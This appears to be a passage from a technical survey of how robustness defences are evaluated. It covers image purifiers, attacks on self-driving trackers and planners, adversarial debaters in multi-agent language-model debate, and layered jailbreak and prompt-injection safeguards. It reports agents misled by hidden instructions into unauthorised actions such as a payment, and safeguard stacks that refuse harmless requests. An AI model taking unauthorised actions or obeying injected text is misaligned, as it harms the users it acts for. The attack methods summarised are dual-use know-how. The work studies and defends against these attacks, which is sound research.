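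Exact gradients alone would not have helped against the original version. Each step already contains a gradient of U, so an attack that uses exact gradients needs U's second derivative. The original network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Each step therefore has the same derivative as the identity function, which makes PGD with exact gradients the same attack as BPDA.

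Du and colleagues therefore trained a version with smooth curves in place of the sharp corners. With 50 purifications, its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under MEFA. The original version's accuracy under BPDA was similar, at about 53.5%, so the original is probably just as weak, but the 6.08% was measured on the smooth version. Running images made to attack the smooth version through the original would test this directly.

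### Attacks limited by appearance

The attacks on purifiers described so far all limit the norm of the change to the image. Kassis and colleagues also used an attack that limits how different the image looks according to LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. This attack can change some pixels by much more than 8/255, so its results are not comparable with those of the norm-bounded attacks.

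The attack adapts a method for removing watermarks from images. It passes the image through filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours, and learns separate blending weights for every pixel. These changes are smooth and spread over many pixels, so the purifier's noise hides them less easily than it hides sharp changes to single pixels. Even with a majority vote, DiffPure kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet, and GDMP kept less than 0.4% on both. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did no better, at 0.78%.

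Kassis and colleagues set the LPIPS limit at 0.05, a value from earlier research, and argue that people would not notice such changes.

### Purifiers from 2026 that report surviving stronger attacks

TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas, denoises the image at two or three noise levels and combines the results. The version with two levels moves the image towards

target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse)

where "coarse" is the result from the higher noise level and "fine" the result from the lower one. If a pixel is 0.40 in the coarse result and 0.50 in the fine one, γ = 1.5 gives a target of 0.55. The coarse result contains less of the adversarial change, and the fine one preserves more detail. Another version, TARO-AA, adds a model of adversarial changes trained on attacked images. The norm-bounded results on CIFAR-10 are:

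| Attack | TARO | TARO-AA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT, 20 steps, gradient approximated in one step | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| BPDA with EOT, 50 steps | 88.90% | 92.49% |
| AutoAttack with EOT through the whole purification, 128 images | 71.09% | 87.50% |

TARO's accuracy was about 17 points lower when the attack followed the whole purification, so 71.09% is the best estimate of its robustness. TARO-AA was at most about six points less accurate under these attacks than on clean images. By these results, TARO-AA would be far more robust than the best adversarially trained classifier mentioned earlier, which had 75.28% accuracy.

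The results for TARO call for caution because AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with EOT in Lee and Kim's tests of diffusion purifiers, and because the PGD attack on TARO used only an approximate gradient. A more demanding test would use PGD with EOT and compute gradients through the whole purification process.

The other reason is that TARO treats its target as fixed while it computes each update. If an attack did the same, its gradient would never pass through the denoiser, and the attack would be little better than identity BPDA. Wesego and Rooshenas write that only the purifier's own update treats the target as fixed. When they removed this feature from the purifier as a check, accuracy fell by only one or two points. But they used the PGD attack with the approximate gradient, so the result is weak evidence about a full attack.

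They also ran the appearance-limited attack from *DiffBreak* on TARO-AA, using 64 images. It kept 90.10% accuracy, while a version of DiffPure kept none.

NADD (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure. To keep the content recognisable, it steers the image towards a random point near the input, but not so near that it restores the adversarial change. It needs at most 38 steps, few enough to compute exact gradients through the whole purifier. It takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with about 47 seconds for a purifier designed by Lee and Kim.

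Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. They also attack NADD using PGD with EOT, averaging 20 gradients per step, but on ImageNet they run only 20 steps, and a longer attack might lower accuracy further. For DiffPure, with the same classifier design and budget, Lee and Kim measured 38.71% accuracy after 20 steps using the surrogate, while Du and colleagues measured 22% after 50 steps using exact gradients, though on only 100 images.

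Nguyen and colleagues say that NADD does not rely on masked gradients, but also suggest that extra noise helps by misleading attacks that depend on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, an attack that averages more gradients per step should recover some of the lost accuracy in its estimates and reduce NADD's robustness.

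## Driving systems that combine detection, tracking and planning

A self-driving car's camera network feeds several other modules, which can stop an attack even though engineers did not add most of them as defences. Researchers have often attacked the camera network alone (reduced-only testing), which has usually made the whole system look weaker than it is. An attack has component-level success if it fools the network under test, and system-level success if the car then does something wrong, such as driving past a stop sign. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving cars. About 90% of the papers measured component-level success, and only about a quarter measured system-level success.

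### From the camera to the brakes

In a typical system, an object detector draws a labelled box around each object in a camera frame. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into tracks, one per object, each with an estimated position and velocity. A prediction module uses the tracks to estimate where each object will move, a planner chooses a path and speed for the vehicle, and a controller turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

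Engineers design the tracker to ignore brief mistakes by the detector. It starts a track only after the detector has found an object in H frames, and deletes a track only after R frames without a matching box. One recommended setting for video at 30 frames per second is H = 6 and R = 60. With these values, the tracker keeps a car's track even if an attack hides the car from the detector for 45 frames, and a single detection resets the count of missed frames. A phantom car that appears for only five frames never gets a track.

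### Hijacking a track

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, pointed out that an attack on the detector alone must succeed in 60 consecutive frames to erase an object. They expressed this as a success rate of over 98%, which no published attack had reached. Even that rate may not be enough. If failures are independent, an attack that works on 98.3% of frames has only about a 36% chance of succeeding on all 60 frames in a given run. If failures cluster at certain distances, the average success rate is a poor guide to the longest run of successes.

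Tracker hijacking is an attack that exploits the way a tracker corrects errors. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position from its estimated velocity and then adjusts the estimate using the detector's new bounding box. The attacker's patch hides the real box and makes the detector report another one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to accept as the same object.

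Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and stationary in the picture, and the tracker matches a box to a track if they share at least 30% of their combined area. The attacker shifts the box by 30 pixels for one frame. The shared area is 70/130, or 54%, so the tracker accepts the box. If the filter gives the new box full weight, it estimates a velocity of 30 pixels per frame and predicts a shift of 60 pixels in the next frame. When the real box reappears at its old position, it shares only 40/160, or 25%, with the prediction, so the tracker treats it as a new object. The false track can drift for up to 60 frames, and the real car has no track until the detector has found it six times.

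A real filter gives the new box only partial weight, so the attack needed two or three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time on 20 driving videos, while the attack on the detector alone succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted for R frames. Hijacking could make the tracker place a parked car in the victim's path for two seconds, or miss the car ahead for a fifth of a second.

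Jia and colleagues selected the videos by hand and altered them digitally. They counted an attack as successful when the tracker could no longer match the real object to any existing track, so their results show that tracking failed but not that a car would have crashed. *ControlLoc* (2024) later presented a version of the attack that uses a physical patch.

### Stop signs that the car still obeys

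Shen and colleagues tested three published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector, in a simulator under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. One attack hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it caused stop-sign violations only at 10 mph. The other two never caused any. The tracker had usually registered the sign from further away, and only a slow car spent long enough near the sign for the tracker to delete it.

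In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed altered signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then gave a simulated car the same detection rates, along with a tracker, planner and controller. The five combinations of attack and detector had component-level success rates between 5.2% and 71.2%, but none caused a violation in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

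The 71.2% success rate is misleading even as a component-level figure. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 metres the detector could not find an unaltered sign either. Calculated the same way, the rate for an unaltered sign would be about 66%. The attack reduced detection only within 10 metres, when a car at these speeds should already be braking.

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacks were optimised. Earlier attackers had trained their patches on sign sizes drawn evenly from a wide range. But a sign's size in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed sees each size with a frequency proportional to 1/s². For example, a sign is 40 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is 80 pixels wide. The new attacks used this distribution and concentrated on the distances between the point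 where the detector first finds the sign and the last point where the car can still stop.

| Detector | Speed | Violations, published attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result also required an extra term in the loss to make the pattern smoother.

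The zeros in the third column support the conclusion that the component tests had exaggerated the danger from the published attacks, which mostly failed at the distances where the car decides to stop. But the zeros are not evidence that the system is robust. Nobody had designed the published attacks to defeat a tracker, and the same tracker, planner and controller failed once the attack was aimed at those distances.

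The zero results also depend on the car's settings. Wang and colleagues tried six combinations of tracker settings and braking strength with YOLOv5 at 35 mph. The published attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and in 50% when the tracker deleted a track after five missed frames and the car braked gently. The redesigned attack averaged 98%. In a separate test, a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians caused collisions in about 47% of runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%. An attack on the detector alone can therefore be dangerous if the later modules leave little margin for error.

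The simulation may slightly favour the car because it drops each detection independently. On a real road, misses probably come in longer runs, which are more likely to make the tracker delete a track.

### Driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition for software agents that drive a simulated car. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (November 2025), Wong, Li and colleagues attacked three of its open-source agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. They tested the attacks on a straight road and a right turn in one simulated town, where all three agents normally drive without infractions.

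The attacker knows the parameters of the agent's camera model and can place patches in the scene, but cannot alter anything else. The attacker optimises the patches without access to the other sensors, the GPS-based rules or the PID feedback controller that turns a planned path into steering and throttle commands. Some patches are meant to stop the car, and others to steer it out of its lane or make it miss the turn.

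| Attack | Agent | Camera model fooled | Driving failure | With the agent's rules switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | TCP, NEAT, Rails | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Steering | TCP | Yes | No | Car leaves its lane |
| Steering | NEAT | Yes | No | Still no failure |

If the model's planned path points too far from the next GPS target, TCP and NEAT both steer towards the target instead. This rule checks direction, not speed, which probably explains why it did not prevent the stopping attacks. NEAT still made the turn with its rules off, and Wong and colleagues think this was probably because of its PID controller.

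They also replaced the model's steering output with a constant left turn to simulate a perfectly successful attack. The car stayed in its lane until they switched the rules off, so a stronger patch that produced the same output would have failed too. But a constant left turn is the kind of large deviation that the rule catches, and an attacker who knew the rule's limit could try a smaller one. According to Wong and colleagues' analysis, the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town, but the analysis does not establish whether such attacks are possible in the other locations.

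The study covers only two locations, too few to give a general rate at which fooled models cause driving failures. Wong and colleagues also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which made the intended colours easier to reproduce. The study does show that whether fooling a model causes a driving failure depends on the attacker's goal, since patches made the same agents stop but not turn.

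### Commercial cars that remember signs

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source model. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that had proposed them. Poor transfer may explain some of this gap, because the researchers computed the attacks on public models and did not know which models the cars used.

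They also found that commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, however long that takes. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it, while an attack that fakes a sign needs to succeed only once. If there are ten such moments and an attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it hides a real sign 35% of the time but makes a fake one appear almost every time. At 50% per moment, the figures are 0.1% and 99.9%. Tests of individual components therefore overstate the danger of hiding attacks and understate the danger of fake signs.

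### System-level attacks in 2026

Several attacks published in 2026 produce errors that later modules will accept. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed a fixed pattern for the side of a vehicle. As another car drives past, its view of the pattern changes, and its detector places the vehicle a little further into the lane in each frame. If dₖ is the displacement in frame k and s the intended increase per frame, the attack maximises

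Σₖ dₖ − λ · Σₖ (dₖ₊₁ − dₖ − s)²

With s = 0.5 metres, displacements of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres have no penalty. They increase smoothly, like those of a vehicle cutting in. Displacements of 1.5, 0.2 and 1.3 metres have the same total but a penalty of 3.6λ, because they change abruptly and a tracker might reject them.

The attack caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases on recorded drives. Ju and colleagues assume the attacker knows the detector but not the later modules. But they choose the displacement's direction and size by running candidates through a prediction and planning pipeline, so the attacker needs at least a substitute for those modules.

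In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) attacked cars that share sensor data with each other. A malicious car sends data that shifts the apparent position of a third vehicle by at most half a metre per frame. The error then grew to about 1.4 metres in the tracker and to between 3 and 5 metres in the predicted path. A planner that brakes for vehicles predicted to come too close can then brake when there is no danger.

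The attack succeeded less often at the prediction stage than at the detection stage. In separate single-frame tests on simulated data, with shifts of up to 2 metres, it moved the detected vehicle close to the intended position in 75–94% of cases. When the attacker had full knowledge of the prediction module, the predicted path came dangerously close in 25–46% of simulated scenarios, but in only 11% of scenarios recorded on real roads. In closed-loop simulations, where the car's actions affect what it sees next, the attack caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs and raised the risk of collision in 4 of 10 runs where it made an approaching vehicle seem to move away.

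A long enough attack on the detector alone can also overwhelm a tracker. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) altered 300 consecutive frames so that the detector reported many objects that were not there. They measured the result with HOTA, the square root of the product of detection accuracy and the accuracy of linking objects between frames. With the YOLOv3 detector, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17% across four trackers.

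The fall in HOTA, a score that combines detection and linking accuracy, shows that the trackers could not filter out the false objects, but HOTA can fall this far even if linking is unaffected. For example, if linking accuracy stays at 60%, a drop in detection accuracy from 50% to 4% lowers HOTA from 55% to 15%. Wu and colleagues did not test a planner. They note that a system that tracks only vehicles would often discard false objects labelled as birds or chairs.

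Tracker hijacking was designed for earlier trackers, so it is a borrowed attack when used on newer ones, which carry learned information about each object from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) compares it with attacks designed for these newer trackers. On crowded scenes, hijacking lowered the HOTA of one of them, Samba, from 62.5% to 54.7%, while the best of the new attacks lowered it to 46.9%. For another, MOTR, the difference was only about three points. An evaluator who used only hijacking would have substantially overstated Samba's robustness.

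Closed-loop results can be hard to interpret too. *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupted the text inputs of driving models that reason about the scene before acting. One model, Alpamayo1, became clearly less safe, but some types of incident did not become more common. When the model was already driving badly, the attack sometimes replaced one type of failure with another. A test that counts only one type of incident could therefore miss the harm an attack causes.

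## Language models that debate or screen one another

Developers mainly combine language models for safety by having several models debate an answer, or by surrounding one model with filters and guard models that screen its inputs and outputs. Evaluators often test these systems with attacks written for a single model, so the results again depend on whether the attack targets the whole system.

### Debate as a defence

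In a multi-agent debate, several models, called agents, answer the same question separately. Each agent then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, for a fixed number of rounds. Researchers first used debate to improve reasoning. In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) tested whether debate also makes models less likely to respond harmfully to hostile prompts.

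Their prompts came from a public collection of 38,961 attempts by crowdworkers to make Anthropic's models misbehave. They selected 100 conversations by the collection's harmlessness score and used only the opening messages. Pairs of agents then debated for two rounds, with each agent instructed to be harmless, neutral or harmful. A classifier scored every response for toxicity from 0 to 1, an estimate of how likely the response is to be offensive.

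| Agent | Partner | Toxicity before | Toxicity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Llama 2 | None, revises its own answer | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Harmful Llama 2 | Harmful Llama 2 | 0.62 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Harmful Llama 2 | Harmless Llama 2 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Harmless Llama 2 | Harmful Llama 2 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Neutral Davinci | Harmful Davinci | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Harmful Davinci | Neutral Davinci | 0.67 | 0.83 |

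The harmful Llama agent improved most when it debated a harmless one. Debating another harmful agent helped it no more than revising its own answer, so the benefit came from the harmless partner rather than from debate itself. The harmless agent got worse, though by less than its partner improved. With Davinci, an older OpenAI model, both agents became more toxic. Even at best, the harmful agent ended well above the 0.27 that the harmless model scored on its own, so a developer with both models would do better to use only the harmless one.

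This is a transfer test, because Chern and colleagues took prompts that crowdworkers had written for single models and replayed them on debating ones. They state that they tried only existing prompts, so they did not test debate against an attacker who knows that the agents will read each other's answers. Using only the opening messages probably weakened the attacks further, since some crowdworkers may have needed several turns. The toxicity score is an imperfect measure of harm, because a polite and detailed answer to a dangerous question may not sound offensive.

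### When one debater is the attacker

Some of the agents in that test were harmful, but none was trying to persuade the others. Later studies gave the attacker control of a debater. Unlike an attacker who only supplies a hostile prompt, this one has to compromise part of the system or join it legitimately, as could happen when agents from different companies work together. The attacker then gets a vote and can address the other agents in every round. The two threats need separate tests because a debate could withstand either one and still fail against the other.

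In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues gave one of three debaters a wrong answer and told it to convince the other two. After three rounds, the system returned the majority's answer. Its accuracy was between 10% and almost 40% lower than in an honest debate.

Part of that loss would occur even if the adversarial debater persuaded no one. If three honest debaters are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If one of them instead always votes for a wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time.

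The change in accuracy between the first round and the last is a better measure of persuasion, because the adversary votes in both. For GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points over the debate, depending on the dataset. For GPT-4o, it changed by between −6 and +9 points, and the honest debaters agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start. Amayuelas and colleagues found that adding agents or rounds helped little. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy and also finds that adding agents or rounds is not a reliable remedy.

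Mixing different models may help more than adding more models. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) started with three copies of Llama 3.1 70B debating hard mathematics problems, then replaced one copy with a different model. The first two columns of figures show how the honest agents revised their answers after first reading the others' answers.

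| Third debater | Answers changed | Changes that ended in a wrong answer | Final accuracy of honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, honest | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Different model, honest | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| Different model, adversarial | 44% | 90% | 22% |

The honest agents changed their answers far more often when the adversary was present. Changes to a wrong answer therefore rose from 11% of all answers to about 40%, even though the 89% and 90% are nearly equal.

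Nilayam and colleagues conclude that adding a different model is worthwhile unless it is very likely to be adversarial. Their preferred measure is the share of changes that end in a wrong answer, and by that measure the addition helps on average if the chance of an adversary is below about 98%. For final accuracy, the threshold is lower, at 59% (29/49), because an honest addition raises accuracy by 29 points and an adversarial one lowers it by 20.

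They also tested panels that already contained an adversary. With two honest copies of Llama and one adversarial copy, at least one honest agent abandoned a right answer on 31% of the questions that both had initially answered correctly. When a different honest model replaced one of the honest copies, the rate fell to 6%. Some of the improvement may come from the replacement's own ability, because it counts as one of the two honest agents.

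*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a system in which five agents debate and another model, the orchestrator, hands out the task and writes the final answer. Attacks designed for single agents were somewhat less successful against the debate. Jailbreaks succeeded 88% as often as they did against one agent, and false documents planted to cause wrong answers succeeded 74% as often. But when the attacker hid instructions in files that the agents read while working, unauthorised actions were 1.2 to 3 times as common with debate.

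One of these tasks authorised only a change of address. A single agent under attack made only that change. In the debate, two of the five agents initially recommended an unauthorised payment, the other three later agreed, and the orchestrator made it.

Liu and colleagues used the same attack text against the debate and the single agent, so a version adapted to the debate might raise all of these ratios.

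In a further test, the attacker controlled three of the five debaters, enough to win any majority vote, and had them argue for the same wrong answer. Of the questions the system had answered correctly without an attack, it now got 28.3% wrong with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The orchestrator weighs the evidence instead of counting votes, and at most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer changed their answer. But an attacker who controlled the orchestrator succeeded every time, so the system's security depends heavily on that one component.

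In the same tests, unauthorised actions occurred on 49% of questions with GPT-4o and 7% with GPT-6 Astra. These figures include every unauthorised action during an attack, even any that would have happened without it. In one example, the orchestrator created a file for its analysis although the user had asked only for an answer.

### Three ways to measure a stack of safeguards

Many deployed models have no debaters but several safeguards. A filter may check the prompt, a guard model may classify requests and answers as safe or harmful, and a probe, which is a small classifier, may read the main model's internal values. Developers stack these safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that an evaluator can measure:

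- **Separate vulnerability.** The evaluator attacks each safeguard alone, with prompts tailored to it, and records which harmful requests succeed. This shows whether the same requests can get past each safeguard, but every safeguard faces different prompts.
- **Joint failure.** The evaluator gives two safeguards the same prompt and records how often both fail.
- **Stack failure.** The evaluator attacks the assembled system. This is the risk that a deployer actually faces.

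If two safeguards fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts, the joint failure rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each fails on 10% of prompts. If the failures are independent, ρ is 0 and both safeguards fail on 1%. At ρ = 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5%, and the total is 5.5%. The second safeguard still nearly halves the failure rate, but independence would have cut it by a factor of ten.

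Even if each safeguard is vulnerable on its own, the formula cannot show that the stack will fail. Two safeguards may be easy to defeat separately but not together, as with the classifier and detector in the earlier worked example. Some safeguards also rewrite the prompt or change how the model responds, so later ones receive different input than they did when tested alone.

### Seven safeguards on two small models

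Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on 100 harmful requests. They attacked with a genetic search and with a search run by another language model, and adapted both to the safeguard under test. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Vicuna-7B, their main target.

| Safeguard | Genetic search | Language-model search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Filter for unlikely text | 0.72 | 0.24 |
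| Filter for unusual tokens | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Probe on an early layer | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The language-model search tried about 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search, which probably explains why it usually succeeded less often. However, it did much better than the genetic search against the guard model, which the smaller number of candidates cannot explain. The guard was the only safeguard that looked worth having against the genetic search, but it lowered the language-model search's success rate only from 0.22 to 0.19. The refusal prompt made no difference to the genetic search and was the best defence against the language-model search.

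Testing a defence only on requests in their original wording can be very misleading. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests worded that way, but none of the versions that the genetic search produced.

To interpret the correlations between safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran the genetic search three times with no safeguard. The runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. Pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard had similar correlations, between 0.49 and 0.65, so these figures alone do not show that the safeguards share weaknesses. Most of the correlation comes from some requests being easier than others. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17.

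Correlations between the guard's failures and those of the other safeguards were much lower, from 0.01 to 0.11, but this does not show that the guard complements them. Two safeguards' failures can correlate strongly only if they are about equally common. The guard's failure rate was 0.03 and that of the filter for unlikely text was 0.72, so the highest possible correlation between them was 0.11, the value the study measured.

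The test for joint failure gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The guard blocked 786, but two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30. The filter for unlikely text and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their correlation was exactly 1. The correlations mostly show that four of the seven safeguards blocked almost nothing, and they are weak evidence of whether the safeguards work in different ways.

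A defence can also block many prompts yet prevent few attacks from succeeding. On the second target, Llama-2-7B, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly changed how many attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of the safeguards as one stack, leaving out the guard because it blocked too much for a useful comparison. In separate tests, 47% of requests had defeated all six safeguards, so the same share would be expected to get through the stack. The attack on the stack succeeded on 57%. On Llama-2, the expected rate was 1.3% and the actual rate was 6.3%. The failure rates of all four pairs tested on Vicuna were also 7 to 9 percentage points higher than expected from the separate tests.

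Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but the randomness of the search may explain much of them. With no safeguard, each run succeeds on 74% of requests, and the correlation between runs is 0.62, so by the formula two runs both succeed on about 67%. Counting only the requests that succeeded twice would understate the attack's success rate by about 7 points, even with no safeguards to interact. Either way, nobody can rely on a stack's failure rate calculated from separate attacks.

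False refusals are better evidence of interactions between safeguards, since measuring them doesn't require searching for an attack. When the seven safeguards were each tested alone on 100 harmless requests, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. On a second set of harmless requests, it refused 398 of 400.

Both targets are small models from 2023, and each attack used only one message. The rates and the ranking of the safeguards may not apply to current models.

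### Screening the actions of newer agents

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint failure with much newer models, which judged whether an AI agent should be allowed to take a proposed action, such as deleting a database. On 560 actions that a safeguard should block, two judges from the same developer each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

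Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers. Since 0.105 to the power 1.32 is about 0.05, that pair of judges was equivalent to 1.32 layers. If a request for human review counts as a miss, any two of the four main judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1.

A safeguard's performance on its own was a poor guide to what it added to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through. Miss rates also depended on how referrals to human review were scored. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they did not.

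The actions in this study came from fixed collections, and nobody adapted them to the safeguards, so the near-independence of the two layers offers little assurance against an attacker who looks for actions that both miss. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection they were not designed for.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, compared fixed attacks with tailored ones. They tested 66 configurations of 13 defences against prompt injection, stacking up to four at a time, and then wrote new attacks for three of the stacks, taking account of every defence and the order in which they ran.

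| Stack | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers around outside text, with a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Check on each action, with removal of command-like text | 50% | 0% | 11% |
| Four defences | 5% | 0% | 8% |

The four-defence stack stopped every fixed attack, partly because its agent did hardly anything. Tailored attacks succeeded against it as often as against the two-defence stack that completed 77.5% of harmless tasks. In most of the failed tasks, one defence removed or changed information that another needed, or several restrictions combined to block the agent. When Chen and colleagues preserved some of this information, the four-defence stack completed 35% of harmless tasks and still stopped every fixed attack. They do not report tailored attacks on this repaired version.

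### Stacks that largely held

Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that adaptive attacks defeat most published language-model defences, but some layered systems have since done better. The most thoroughly tested is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Throughout each conversation, a probe computes a score from the main model's internal activations. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system blocks or allows it based on a weighted average of the two scores.

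Human testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They attacked the whole system, as they had done with three earlier versions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost |
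|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets the system to answer all eight questions in that much detail. The system blocked 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance did not come from refusing a large share of requests.

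This is strong evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but weaker evidence that it is more robust than its predecessors. At the rate found for the two-classifier version, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, which is hardly different from one. The testers had found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier version either, but experts outside the paid testing programme later found one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

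Combining a probe with a classifier also fits Yang's finding that different kinds of safeguard work well together. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier tests, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. In these exchanges, the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used for the comparison, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well.

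In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) labels each source with its level of trust and has a 26-billion-parameter model reduce less trusted text to plain facts before using it in an answer. The share of injected instructions that failed rose from 27% to 94% on new attacks, and was 87% under adaptive testing. A separate program, which is not a language model, uses only trusted inputs to decide which outside actions may run. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text cannot authorise an action if this program and the labels are secure, though an injection that gets past the model can still distort its answer.

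## Standard attack suites and automatically built attacks

Designing an attack for each defence is slow, which is one reason evaluators reuse old ones. Since 2020, researchers have tried to reduce the need for hand-made attacks by running one fixed suite on every defence, checking whether an attack was strong enough, and having software build the attack. These methods work well on many single networks but often don't cover defences made of several networks.

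### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed many misleading evaluations on badly tuned PGD and too little variety among attacks. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings on every defence and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. Step size can matter a great deal, as it did in the re-test of Pang's ensemble. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and halves them at set checkpoints if progress has slowed. In a run of 100 steps, the first two checkpoints are at steps 22 and 41. If fewer than three quarters of the 19 steps between them raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

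The two APGD attacks differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on probabilities and so loses its gradient when the logits are very large, as in defensive distillation. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If a photograph of a cat has the logits 5, 2 and −1, its DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the probability of "cat" rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, but the DLR is still −0.5. The C&W margin would still have a gradient, but the margin would grow from 3 to 300, so extreme enough rescaling could in principle disrupt this loss too. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

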